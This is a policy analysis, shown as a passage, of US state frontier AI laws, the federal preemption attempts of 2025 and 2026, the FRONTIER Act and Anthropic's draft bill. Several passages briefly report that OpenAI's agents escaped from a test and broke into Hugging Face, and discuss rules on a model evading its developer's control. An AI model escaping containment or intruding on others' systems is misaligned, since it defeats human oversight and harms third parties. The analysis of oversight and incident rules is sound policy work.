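Supporting the bill was one of several steps Anthropic took towards stricter rules. It had objected to a 72-hour reporting deadline in California in 2024, and in 2025 it had not asked for audits to be restored to SB 53. It now supported a bill with both such a deadline and audits, and Fernandez told the Daily Herald that "this kind of enforceable accountability matters more than ever". OpenAI moved further, since in 2024 it had argued that states should leave frontier safety entirely to the federal government.

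### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer does both. An auditor may go easy on the company that pays it, and the law addresses some forms of this problem. It bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the findings. The auditor must have relevant technical experience and disclose any conflicts of interest, and a named lead auditor must sign the report.

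These rules would exclude Curran's neighbour, and they forbid an outright payment for a good result, but an auditor would still want to be hired again. A developer can replace a strict auditor after a year and keep a lenient one indefinitely. The law also does not clearly forbid an auditor from selling other services to the company it audits, which would give it more to lose from a critical report.

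This pressure could be strong because auditors would have so few customers. According to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), the work might go to small specialist firms or to traditional auditors such as Deloitte and KPMG. San Francisco Public Press named five companies above California's thresholds, which Illinois shares. If those five are the whole market, a specialist firm that offends one of them would lose a fifth of its possible clients. A large accountancy firm could more easily lose one, but it would have to bring in people who understand frontier models.

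Nobody supervises the auditors directly. The state does not license them or approve a developer's choice of auditor, and the law does not penalize them for careless work. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to have an audit or departs from its own framework. But the developer has to give the state only a redacted copy of the audit report, and it initially decides what to redact. The developer can also bar the auditor from taking notes or copying documents. That restriction is understandable when the material includes trade secrets, but it would make a disputed finding harder to defend.

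Publication makes up for some of these weaknesses. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish the redacted version and a summary. The report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. A bad report carries no automatic penalty, but the Attorney General, journalists and the company's own employees can read it.

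The audits have the same limit as the clause California dropped. They confirm only that companies comply "with their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). When Pritzker signed the bill, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape it, acknowledged that a company could do everything its framework promised and the model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world" (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

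Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and it could use those fees to pay auditors that it chose itself. This would address the conflict of interest more fully without much new administration, but the state would need staff who could recognise a good auditor. Ball proposes a compromise in which governments authorise and oversee several competing private bodies and developers choose among them. This would add the supervision that Illinois lacks, but it would let developers choose the most lenient body. Ball recognises that this could cause a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it.

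In September, OpenAI backed four California bills on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats, and children's use of chatbots. Newsom signed two of them on 8 September (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). SB 813, one of the bills in California's debate over who may check AI systems, concerns independent verification organisations.

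Standards for auditors would be useful beyond California. Illinois tells its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but TechNet is right that there are no established national standards for auditing AI safety. If California wrote good standards, auditors in Illinois could adopt them before the first reports are due.

### States that copy one another

Lehane of OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for states passing similar laws until they amount to a national baseline, which Congress can later write into federal law. Niedermeyer described the idea to the Illinois Senate in April, before the phrase came into common use. She said Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel", though OpenAI still thought the federal government was well placed to lead.

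Three states can effectively set national rules because developers sell the same models everywhere. Dougherty reports that Illinois legislators estimated the three states have about 20% of the country's people but roughly 40% of its AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine likewise concluded that the three laws had created a de facto national standard.

Illinois had the same reasons to copy other states as New York did, and copying gives the public some protection while Congress argues.

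When states copy each other's laws, they also copy the mistakes. Illinois repeated California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so developers in either state might not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

Copying can also make an early compromise hard to improve. When Illinois added audits, Kudon complained that it "kind of violates the principle" of three states following the same framework. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania, by contrast, worried that "relatively modest baseline accountability standards" could become the long-term norm.

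The states have not harmonised their rules so far. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California, and Illinois then added audits. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill even though it went further than the other two states' rules, so OpenAI evidently accepted some tightening as part of harmonisation.

The two Illinois bills also differed in how they would give way to a future federal law. SB 3444 would have lapsed as soon as the federal government adopted any "overlapping requirements", however weak. SB 315 lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules include incident reporting and independent audits about as strict as those in Illinois. Congress could still preempt the state law with a weaker one.

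## Federal attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to early 2026

Congress could preempt all of these state laws, making them unenforceable. Several AI companies began asking the federal government for preemption in March 2025, before any state had passed a law on frontier models. Over the next year, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried several ways to achieve it. Most of these attempts included no federal rule on catastrophic risk to replace the state rules. Most bills that combined preemption with federal duties came later in 2026.

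### What companies asked for in March 2025

When the White House invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) proposed a "voluntary partnership" between AI companies and the federal government. Companies that joined would work with the Commerce Department on testing their models. In return, they would get threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". OpenAI cited SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier, as an example of such a rule.

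OpenAI described the states' activity as a patchwork of 781 bills, but the example it gave was a bill about catastrophic risks. It wanted relief from the kind of law that California, New York and Illinois later passed.

The table compares its request with those of five other companies. The entries for Meta and Microsoft rely on PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, which summarised the filings after the government released them in April.

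| Company | Request on state laws | Federal duty offered in return |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preempt frontier security rules for companies that join the partnership | None, since joining would be optional |
| Google | Preempt state laws that affect frontier models | A national framework, with no specific duty |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Let the federal government lead on AI models and the states police harmful conduct | None, and no burdensome rules on developing models |
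| Meta | Warned that differing state rules raise costs | None reported |
| Microsoft | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic | None reported | Required testing, if evidence shows critical national security risks |

OpenAI's offer would have given companies a reason to join federal testing, because those that refused would have stayed subject to state law. But a company that joined could then have co-operated as little as it liked. OpenAI and most of its leading competitors had also promised much the same testing under President Biden, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. OpenAI was therefore asking for new legal protection in return for testing it had largely promised already. The Verge Today (2025) reported that Dean Ball, who favours a safe harbour for developers that submit to private oversight, said the proposal "confuses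 me a little bit". It also noted that the proposal contained no national framework to replace the state laws.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called for a "unified national framework for frontier AI models" focused on national security, but did not say what the framework should require. Google wanted the government to regulate particular applications of AI, and only where "demonstrably necessary". It also wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", in a passage quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Google had made a similar argument in Brussels. Under either version, nobody would have a duty to stop a terrorist from using a model to make a pathogen.

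Andreessen Horowitz was more open about wanting no such duty. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) argued on the firm's behalf that no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law does forbid using one to hurt someone. They wanted governments to punish harmful uses of AI in the same way. This works for fraud, where the state can prosecute the offender and compensate the victim, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe.

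Of the six, only Anthropic (2025) was reported to have accepted a possible legal duty to test for catastrophic risks. It wrote that if there was evidence of critical risks to national security, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". It wanted the government to build the capacity to gather that evidence first. But Anthropic's own tests had already found "concerning improvements" in its newest model's ability to help with parts of biological weapons development, so it could reasonably have asked for the requirement straight away.

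A month before the companies filed, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A company that privately favoured a federal duty had little to gain by proposing one to this administration. Platformer observed that Anthropic framed its concerns in terms of national security, and that Meta spent most of its filing defending open models. The filings are good evidence of what companies thought they could get in 2025, but weaker evidence of what they would have accepted from a different government.

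### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans in Congress soon went much further than OpenAI had proposed. They added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. The clause also covered AI systems and automated decision systems, and applied to both existing and new laws.

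The moratorium would have suspended the state rules until 2035, even if Congress passed no federal rules to replace them. It would have required nothing from developers in return, whereas OpenAI had proposed tying preemption to a testing partnership.

Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium. Anthropic had told the White House in March that AI systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. If that forecast was right, the moratorium would have kept states from regulating AI during most of the period when catastrophic-risk rules mattered most.

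The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the clause, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which describes the vote as a defeat for technology companies. Preemption was less unpopular than the margin suggests. Republicans held the Senate and nearly all of them voted to remove the clause, but the Republican president pursued preemption again within months. Some presumably objected to this clause rather than to preemption itself, or did not want it to delay the tax bill.

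Companies kept lobbying after the vote. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that by August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation. PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest 'Tens of Millions' to Combat State-Level AI Bills* reported that industry lobbyists were looking for another bill to which they could attach the ban. Late in 2025, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year, but this failed too. The attempt fits the strategy PYMNTS described, but that does not show which companies, if any, asked to use the defence bill.

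### Preemption without Congress

Meanwhile, the White House had begun looking for ways to act without Congress. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed withholding federal funding from states with burdensome AI rules, according to Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*. On 8 December Trump announced that he would sign a "ONE RULE Executive Order", and three days later he signed Executive Order 14365.

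The order gave the administration two main ways to pressure states. It required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. The Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to take further steps.

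These federal efforts did not repeal any state law. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) judged it "far from certain" that they would succeed, because the administration's likely legal theories faced significant obstacles in court. Before the order was issued, OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March filing that preempting state laws "will require an act of Congress", so it knew that a president could not do this alone. The National Law Review suggested that the footnote might already have undermined the order's legal foundation. That overstates the footnote's importance, because a judge would decide the question independently of OpenAI's view.

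The FTC missed its 11 March 2026 deadline. On 1 July it voted to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to override state law.

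An order can still change state policy if legislators would rather avoid a lawsuit. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have hastened this, but legislators had already voted in 2025 to delay the act, and Governor Jared Polis had asked Congress to preempt it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described both actions to Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*.

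The order did not stop the main laws on catastrophic risk. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois added its audit requirement the following summer.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its seven priorities included child protection, copyright, free speech and preemption of "cumbersome" state laws. None of the headings mentioned catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection, and would still control their own use of AI, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The framework favoured using existing regulators over creating a new one for AI.

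This division suits everyday harms better than catastrophes. A state consumer protection office can pursue a company that cheats its customers with a chatbot. But no general law requires a developer to publish a safety framework or report that its agents have escaped from a test, so both requirements would disappear in a state that kept only its general laws.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that the framework "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". Representative Yvette Clarke called it "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", according to Common Dreams. The framework resembled what Google and Andreessen Horowitz had requested a year earlier, including the reliance on existing rules. But the administration had opposed AI regulation since its first weeks, so the companies may have asked for what it already wanted to do.

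### Is there a patchwork?

Supporters of preemption argue that each of the fifty states will write its own AI laws and that companies will struggle to follow them all. They usually start by citing the number of bills. OpenAI counted 781 by mid-March 2025, and Joel Kaplan of Meta cited about 1,100 for the whole year in Axios' *Inside the AI race*, a sponsored interview. CCIA counted 1,134. Mintz's *Meta Platforms, Inc.'s AI Policies Under Investigation* (2025) put the number at 260 for the first half of the year, a third of what OpenAI had counted by March. The totals evidently depend on what each organisation considers an AI bill.

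Most bills also fail. CCIA counted 131 enacted out of the 1,134, or about one in nine, and Mintz counted 22 out of 260. A company needs to watch the bills that fail, and may spend money fighting them, but it never has to comply with them.

Very few of the successful bills addressed catastrophic risk. Mintz lists deepfakes, election misinformation and transparency among their subjects. When CCIA published its figures in November 2025, SB 53, one of the 131 laws, appears to have been the only state law in force or due to take effect that dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models.

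A developer can comply with all three frontier AI laws passed by July 2026 at once. An incident report that meets the deadline in New York and Illinois also meets California's longer one. A framework detailed enough for New York is more than detailed enough for California, and hiring an auditor for Illinois doesn't violate the other two laws. Having to file several reports and track small differences in wording is a nuisance, but the heavier duties fall only on large companies.

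The argument for preemption is stronger when it comes from companies that use AI in many states, such as Uber and JPMorgan Chase, which also asked the White House for it. A company like Uber may have to follow different state rules on pricing, employment and privacy, and some of those rules could require it to change its product from state to state. That problem has little to do with whether a frontier developer should report a stolen model.

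State frontier laws could become a real patchwork if states began making decisions about individual models. Two states with the power to block a release might disagree about the same model, and because developers release models nationally, the stricter state would in practice decide for everyone. States might also require incompatible tests or auditors. None of the three laws does any of this, but a future one could.

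OpenAI added that state laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That difference in enforcement is real, but a federal safety law would have some of the same problem. The federal government can restrict imports and block foreign services more easily than a state can, but it still could not send an inspector to DeepSeek's offices. The argument would therefore count against almost any rule on American developers.

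### CCIA's $600 billion

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, would come from extra tax revenue rather than lower spending, because Wagener expects that businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and that no independent estimate supports it.

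Those assumptions imply, by a rough calculation, that state laws would hold back AI enough to make the US economy about 1% smaller than it would otherwise be. The federal government usually collects about 17% of what the economy produces, so collecting an extra $561 billion would require about $3.3 trillion more output over the decade, or $330 billion a year.

State AI laws as a whole might slow AI adoption noticeably if states began to regulate every business that used AI to hire, lend or set prices. Catastrophic-risk laws are very unlikely to. An accountancy firm that adopts a chatbot has no duties under SB 53, and the law cannot delay the chatbot's release. SB 53 could slow adoption noticeably only if the cost of some documents and incident reports at a handful of very large companies raised prices across the economy.

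The estimate does not separate those laws from the rest, so Congress cannot use it to decide whether to preempt them. A useful estimate would also subtract the harm that each preempted law would have prevented. That harm is very uncertain for laws about catastrophes, but leaving it out treats it as zero.

### Connecticut and Utah

Without a federal law overriding state AI laws, CCIA had to fight state bills individually. It opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing on 4 March 2026. After the legislature passed the bill, Kyle Sepe of CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont on 7 May to veto it because it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont, a Democrat, signed it.

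Vetoing a state bill to avoid fragmentation leaves the state without a rule and does not create a national standard, so CCIA's argument would have been more persuasive if Congress had been about to pass one. The letter does not show what any particular AI developer thought of SB 5.

Utah's HB 286 was much closer to the frontier laws in other states. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue were nearly the same as those in California's SB 53. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, as in California. The bill would also have required a child protection plan for large chatbots that minors could foreseeably access, and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

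Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, used to work in sales at Google. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican leader of the state Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

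The letter probably mattered, because the bill had been advancing easily and Republican senators had a reason to listen to a Republican White House. It is unclear whether AI companies lobbied on the bill, and Broadband Breakfast names none that did, on either side. Companies may have spoken privately to Utah legislators or the White House, but the documented opposition came from the administration.

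Concern about a patchwork of state laws does not explain the White House's opposition to HB 286 well. The bill used California's thresholds and reporting deadline, so a company that already complied with SB 53 would have had little more to do on catastrophic risk. If inconsistency had been the concern, the White House could have asked Fiefia to drop the provisions that differed from California's, but it called the bill unfixable, rejecting the matching provisions too.

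In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in the primary with 69.5% of the vote. The White House's opposition to his bill did not stop him from winning, though many things decide a primary.

### One national rule, or none

Catastrophic risk is still one of the better subjects for a single national rule. An engineered pathogen released in Ohio would spread to other states, and people in Ohio have no vote on California's safety laws. In *Kevin Frazier Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Frazier argued to the House Judiciary Committee that threats to national security and economic stability make frontier models a federal matter.

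The federal government also has classified information that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks and that an evaluator may need to judge whether a model helps with a nuclear or biological weapon. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that frontier AI requires expertise, resources and access "that no state can fully replicate", and proposes that CAISI lead the testing. A single federal office could receive every incident report and notice when two companies had the same problem. It would also protect people in states that never pass a law.

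These reasons for having a federal rule do not support removing state rules before one exists. The moratorium would not have given CAISI new powers, set up an incident office or required tests. It would have stopped New York from requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours, and would not have required them to report to anyone else.

Preempting the states first would also have made a federal standard harder to pass. A company that faces new duties in several large states has a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for uniform rules. If Congress has already blocked the state laws without imposing federal duties, the company can oppose every federal bill and lose nothing. OpenAI now says Congress should build on the laws states have enacted, because this would make it easier to establish a single national regime. If the moratorium had passed in July 2025, those laws would have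 been unenforceable, and states would have had little reason to write them.

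## The federal frontier AI bills of 2026

In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to combine limits on states' power over AI developers with the federal duties that the failed moratorium had lacked. They published a draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan outlined a third version that would leave stricter state laws in place. By then Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill, and OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules.

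### The June draft

Obernolte had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had persuaded her to act.

Their draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire a licensed auditor every six months. The auditor would have judged whether the framework was adequate and whether the company followed it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The audits under Illinois's new law check only compliance.

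Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. Charlie Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, most liked that it would let the government write detailed rules. The draft would have let CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, license auditors, revoke their licences and set rules on conflicts of interest. Illinois has no such power, and he expects auditors there to compete to cause the least trouble for the companies that pay them. The draft would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. He notes that xAI complies with California's law by describing its practices in cursory and general terms.

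He found a gap in enforcement, though. CAISI could have fined a company for refusing to hire an auditor or open its records, but a company that complied with both requirements might not have had to act on a damning report.

In exchange, the draft would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. People disagreed about how much that covered. Bullock expected courts to consider a law's effect as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court did when California restricted the sale of meat from mistreated pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court held that the sales ban did so in effect. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be blocked if a company could comply only by changing how it trained its model. Bullock therefore concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written.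 He would have accepted federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents that replaced only state rules on those subjects.

Others objected to preemption more broadly. On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states warned that the technology industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reports. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and helps lead Public First, called preemption a "generational mistake". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

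### What changed in July

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into smaller bills. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the House Science Committee approved eleven of them, covering most of the package, in July. The rules on catastrophic risk went into the FRONTIER Act, which the House sent to its Energy and Commerce Committee. The table compares the June draft with the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

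| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Large developers | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
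| Very large developers | No separate class | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Audits | Compliance and adequacy, every six months | Compliance every year, plus adequacy at least every six months for very large developers |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
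| Power to suspend a model | None among the main provisions Bullock lists | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |

The July bill is stricter on most of these points. Its preemption covers fewer subjects and comes close to the swap Bullock had asked for, but never expires.

Under the FRONTIER Act's new thresholds, a laboratory that has spent $3 billion on research and earned only $100 million would count as a large developer, although it escapes the heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois. But the bill would let Commerce only raise the thresholds, not lower them. If better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model with a tenth of today's computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover that model.

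The definition of an incident also improves on those in the state laws. A company would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any "loss of control" of the model, even if no one was hurt. This definition would very probably have covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which California's might not.

An "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, would oversee very large developers. It would decide whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a company expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits, and the model has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $20 billion and the model passes. Much of the benefit would go to the company and its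 customers, but the disaster could harm anyone. A company could also justify almost any risk by forecasting large benefits, and such forecasts are easy to inflate.

The bill only partly closes the gap in enforcement. A very large developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor what it planned to do about each recommendation. The assessor would then give the company a signed opinion on whether the plan was good enough, which the company would have to include in a report to the Commerce Department. If the company failed to respond, the US Attorney General, or any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, could sue for up to $1 million a day. But the bill does not itself require the company to follow the recommendations. It leaves Commerce to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory, so a secretary who disliked regulation could make them very weak.

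Assessors would be almost immune from lawsuits. Victims could sue them only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Careless assessors could lose their licences, a harsher penalty than any they would face in Illinois, but victims could not recover damages from them for carelessness.

### Where the industry stood

Trade associations said more about the June draft than individual AI developers did. ITI, which had flown congressional aides to Austin shortly before the draft came out, supported it, as did the Business Software Alliance. NetChoice was broadly supportive too, but its policy director, Patrick Hedger, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing that might expose trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that labour groups, civil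 society groups and other industry groups opposed the draft.

ITI would accept compulsory audits in exchange for preemption, while NetChoice wanted to renegotiate the audit requirement. A discussion draft doesn't commit anyone to its terms, so either group could praise it while hoping that Congress would later remove the duties and keep the preemption.

The CCIA had argued harder than anyone for one national rulebook, but it was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act on 28 July, Broadband Breakfast notes. Sponsors choose whom they quote, so this is weak evidence that the association disliked the bill. But it suggests that section 9(b), which would displace state rules, was not enough to win the association's public praise.

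Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and third-party audits had support from both large AI companies and safety advocates. His claim is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already backed yearly audits in Illinois, but it does not establish whether Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI supported or opposed either bill. A company can support auditing in general and still object to an assessor who reviews its safety framework twice a year and may judge it inadequate.

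### Anthropic's power to block a model

In June, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for legislators. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models".

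The bill's conditions are narrower than that phrase suggests. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk, and Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The table compares this power with its equivalent in the FRONTIER Act.

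| Question | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm? | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| By what route? | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control | Those, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them |
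| Who decides? | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later |
| Can other agencies act? | No | No, if the ground is imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who checks the developer? | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Assessors licensed by Commerce |

Mother Jones criticised the threshold because the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and fraud would not count at all. That is true, but the FRONTIER Act and the state laws use much the same figures, and ordinary criminal and negligence law would still apply to smaller harms. The magazine also objected to concentrating power in one agency under an administration friendly to the industry, which the FRONTIER Act would do too.

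The other differences matter more. If an evaluator found that a model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce suspend the model. Under Anthropic's draft, as Politico described it, no federal agency could do so, because chemical weapons are not on the list. The draft's reporting deadline is also looser. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment, while under the FRONTIER Act the 72 hours start when the evaluator concludes that the danger is imminent, even if the assessment is unfinished.

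Imminence may be the hardest condition to meet. Anthropic wrote in July that governments should be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, a standard that doesn't require the risk to be imminent. If a model would probably help someone build a pathogen within two years, but nobody was known to be trying, a judge might well find the danger serious but not yet imminent. By the time it became imminent, the model would already be in wide use. The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk, but defines it as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Commerce could argue that the risk is present as soon as the model can do the damage, even if an attack is years away.

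There is a good case for involving a judge, since Anthropic has reason to fear an official who can shut off its product without one. In June, Commerce used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw them from everyone. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* dates the withdrawal to 12 June and the return of access to 1 July. Bullock took no firm view on whether the decision was wise, but complained that the company had no due process and that the government had used powers designed for something else. The administration had also banned Anthropic from Pentagon work in February.

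The FRONTIER Act would not remove that fear. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, more than twice as long as the June suspension, and courts could review it during that time only on constitutional grounds. The developer could demand a hearing, but the Secretary or someone he chose would decide it. Courts can act within hours or days when they have to, so requiring a judge's approval first need not cause much delay. But Commerce would have to make its case while the model was still running, and the developer holds most of the evidence. A better compromise might let Commerce suspend a model immediately but require the department to convince a judge within a week.

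Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but also "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Judging by the differences above, he was right on all three points. No other leading developer is known to have proposed giving the government statutory power to stop a model.

### Anthropic and the states

Anthropic's draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June the company had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* calls the two positions contradictory.

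Anthropic evidently considers the draft a strong federal law. It would create a blocking power that no state has, and would require safety frameworks, reports on new models, independent evaluation, incident reports and whistleblower protection. This is a clear improvement on California's law, which dropped its audits and never included a power to block. It is less clearly an improvement on Illinois's law, which requires an audit every year, because the published accounts of the draft specify only that evaluators would work "periodically".

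States would also lose the ability to go further. This is awkward for Anthropic, which had supported the Illinois audits five months earlier because they went beyond what California and New York required. If Anthropic's preemption clause had been in force that spring, Illinois could not have required them. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which promised to oppose preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. The draft could meet that condition when it passed but no longer meet it two years later, because the federal rules might have fallen behind the technology and states could not respond.

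### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

In March 2025, OpenAI wanted federal oversight to be voluntary, with preemption as the reward for taking part. In September 2026, it asked Congress for mandatory national rules. An obvious explanation for the change is that, between those dates, its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

The dates only partly support this explanation. OpenAI endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois in May, two months before the break-in, and Anthropic published its framework in June, so both companies were already moving towards binding rules. The break-in may have pushed OpenAI from supporting such rules in one state to requesting them from Congress, and it made a voluntary scheme harder to defend. But OpenAI had other reasons to go to Congress. Three states now had laws on frontier models, so it could no longer hope to avoid such laws entirely.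 The action against Anthropic in June had also shown that the government could stop a model without any AI law, and a developer might reasonably prefer a statute with limits and a right of appeal.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, not the break-in, although its text is dated 22 July, the week the news broke. The break-in did provide an easily understood argument for the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) opened with OpenAI's agents and complained that people were treating the break-in as "a giant oopsie". It called Obernolte's bill the strongest federal regulation of AI so far.

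OpenAI's request for mandatory rules does not settle the main dispute, which is whether states could set stricter ones. The June draft, the FRONTIER Act and Trahan's later outline all impose binding duties, so OpenAI could consistently support any of them. But it also wants CAISI to lead the testing and Congress to build a single national regime based on the state laws, which suggests it wants federal law to limit what states can require. If California or Illinois could still demand more, companies would face a national minimum and several stricter state regimes. OpenAI made a large concession when it dropped its demand that participation be optional, but it still prefers one federal regulator to many state ones.

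### What happens to a yearly audit

According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan released an outline on 19 November that would replace section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws stand. The new version would also widen incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues' summary of Politico's account. It would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its successors with little human work. Trahan had not published a full text by the end of November.

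Illinois's audit law shows the difference between the two approaches. From 1 January 2028, it requires every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor once a year. Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act as introduced and the president signs it on 1 July 2027.

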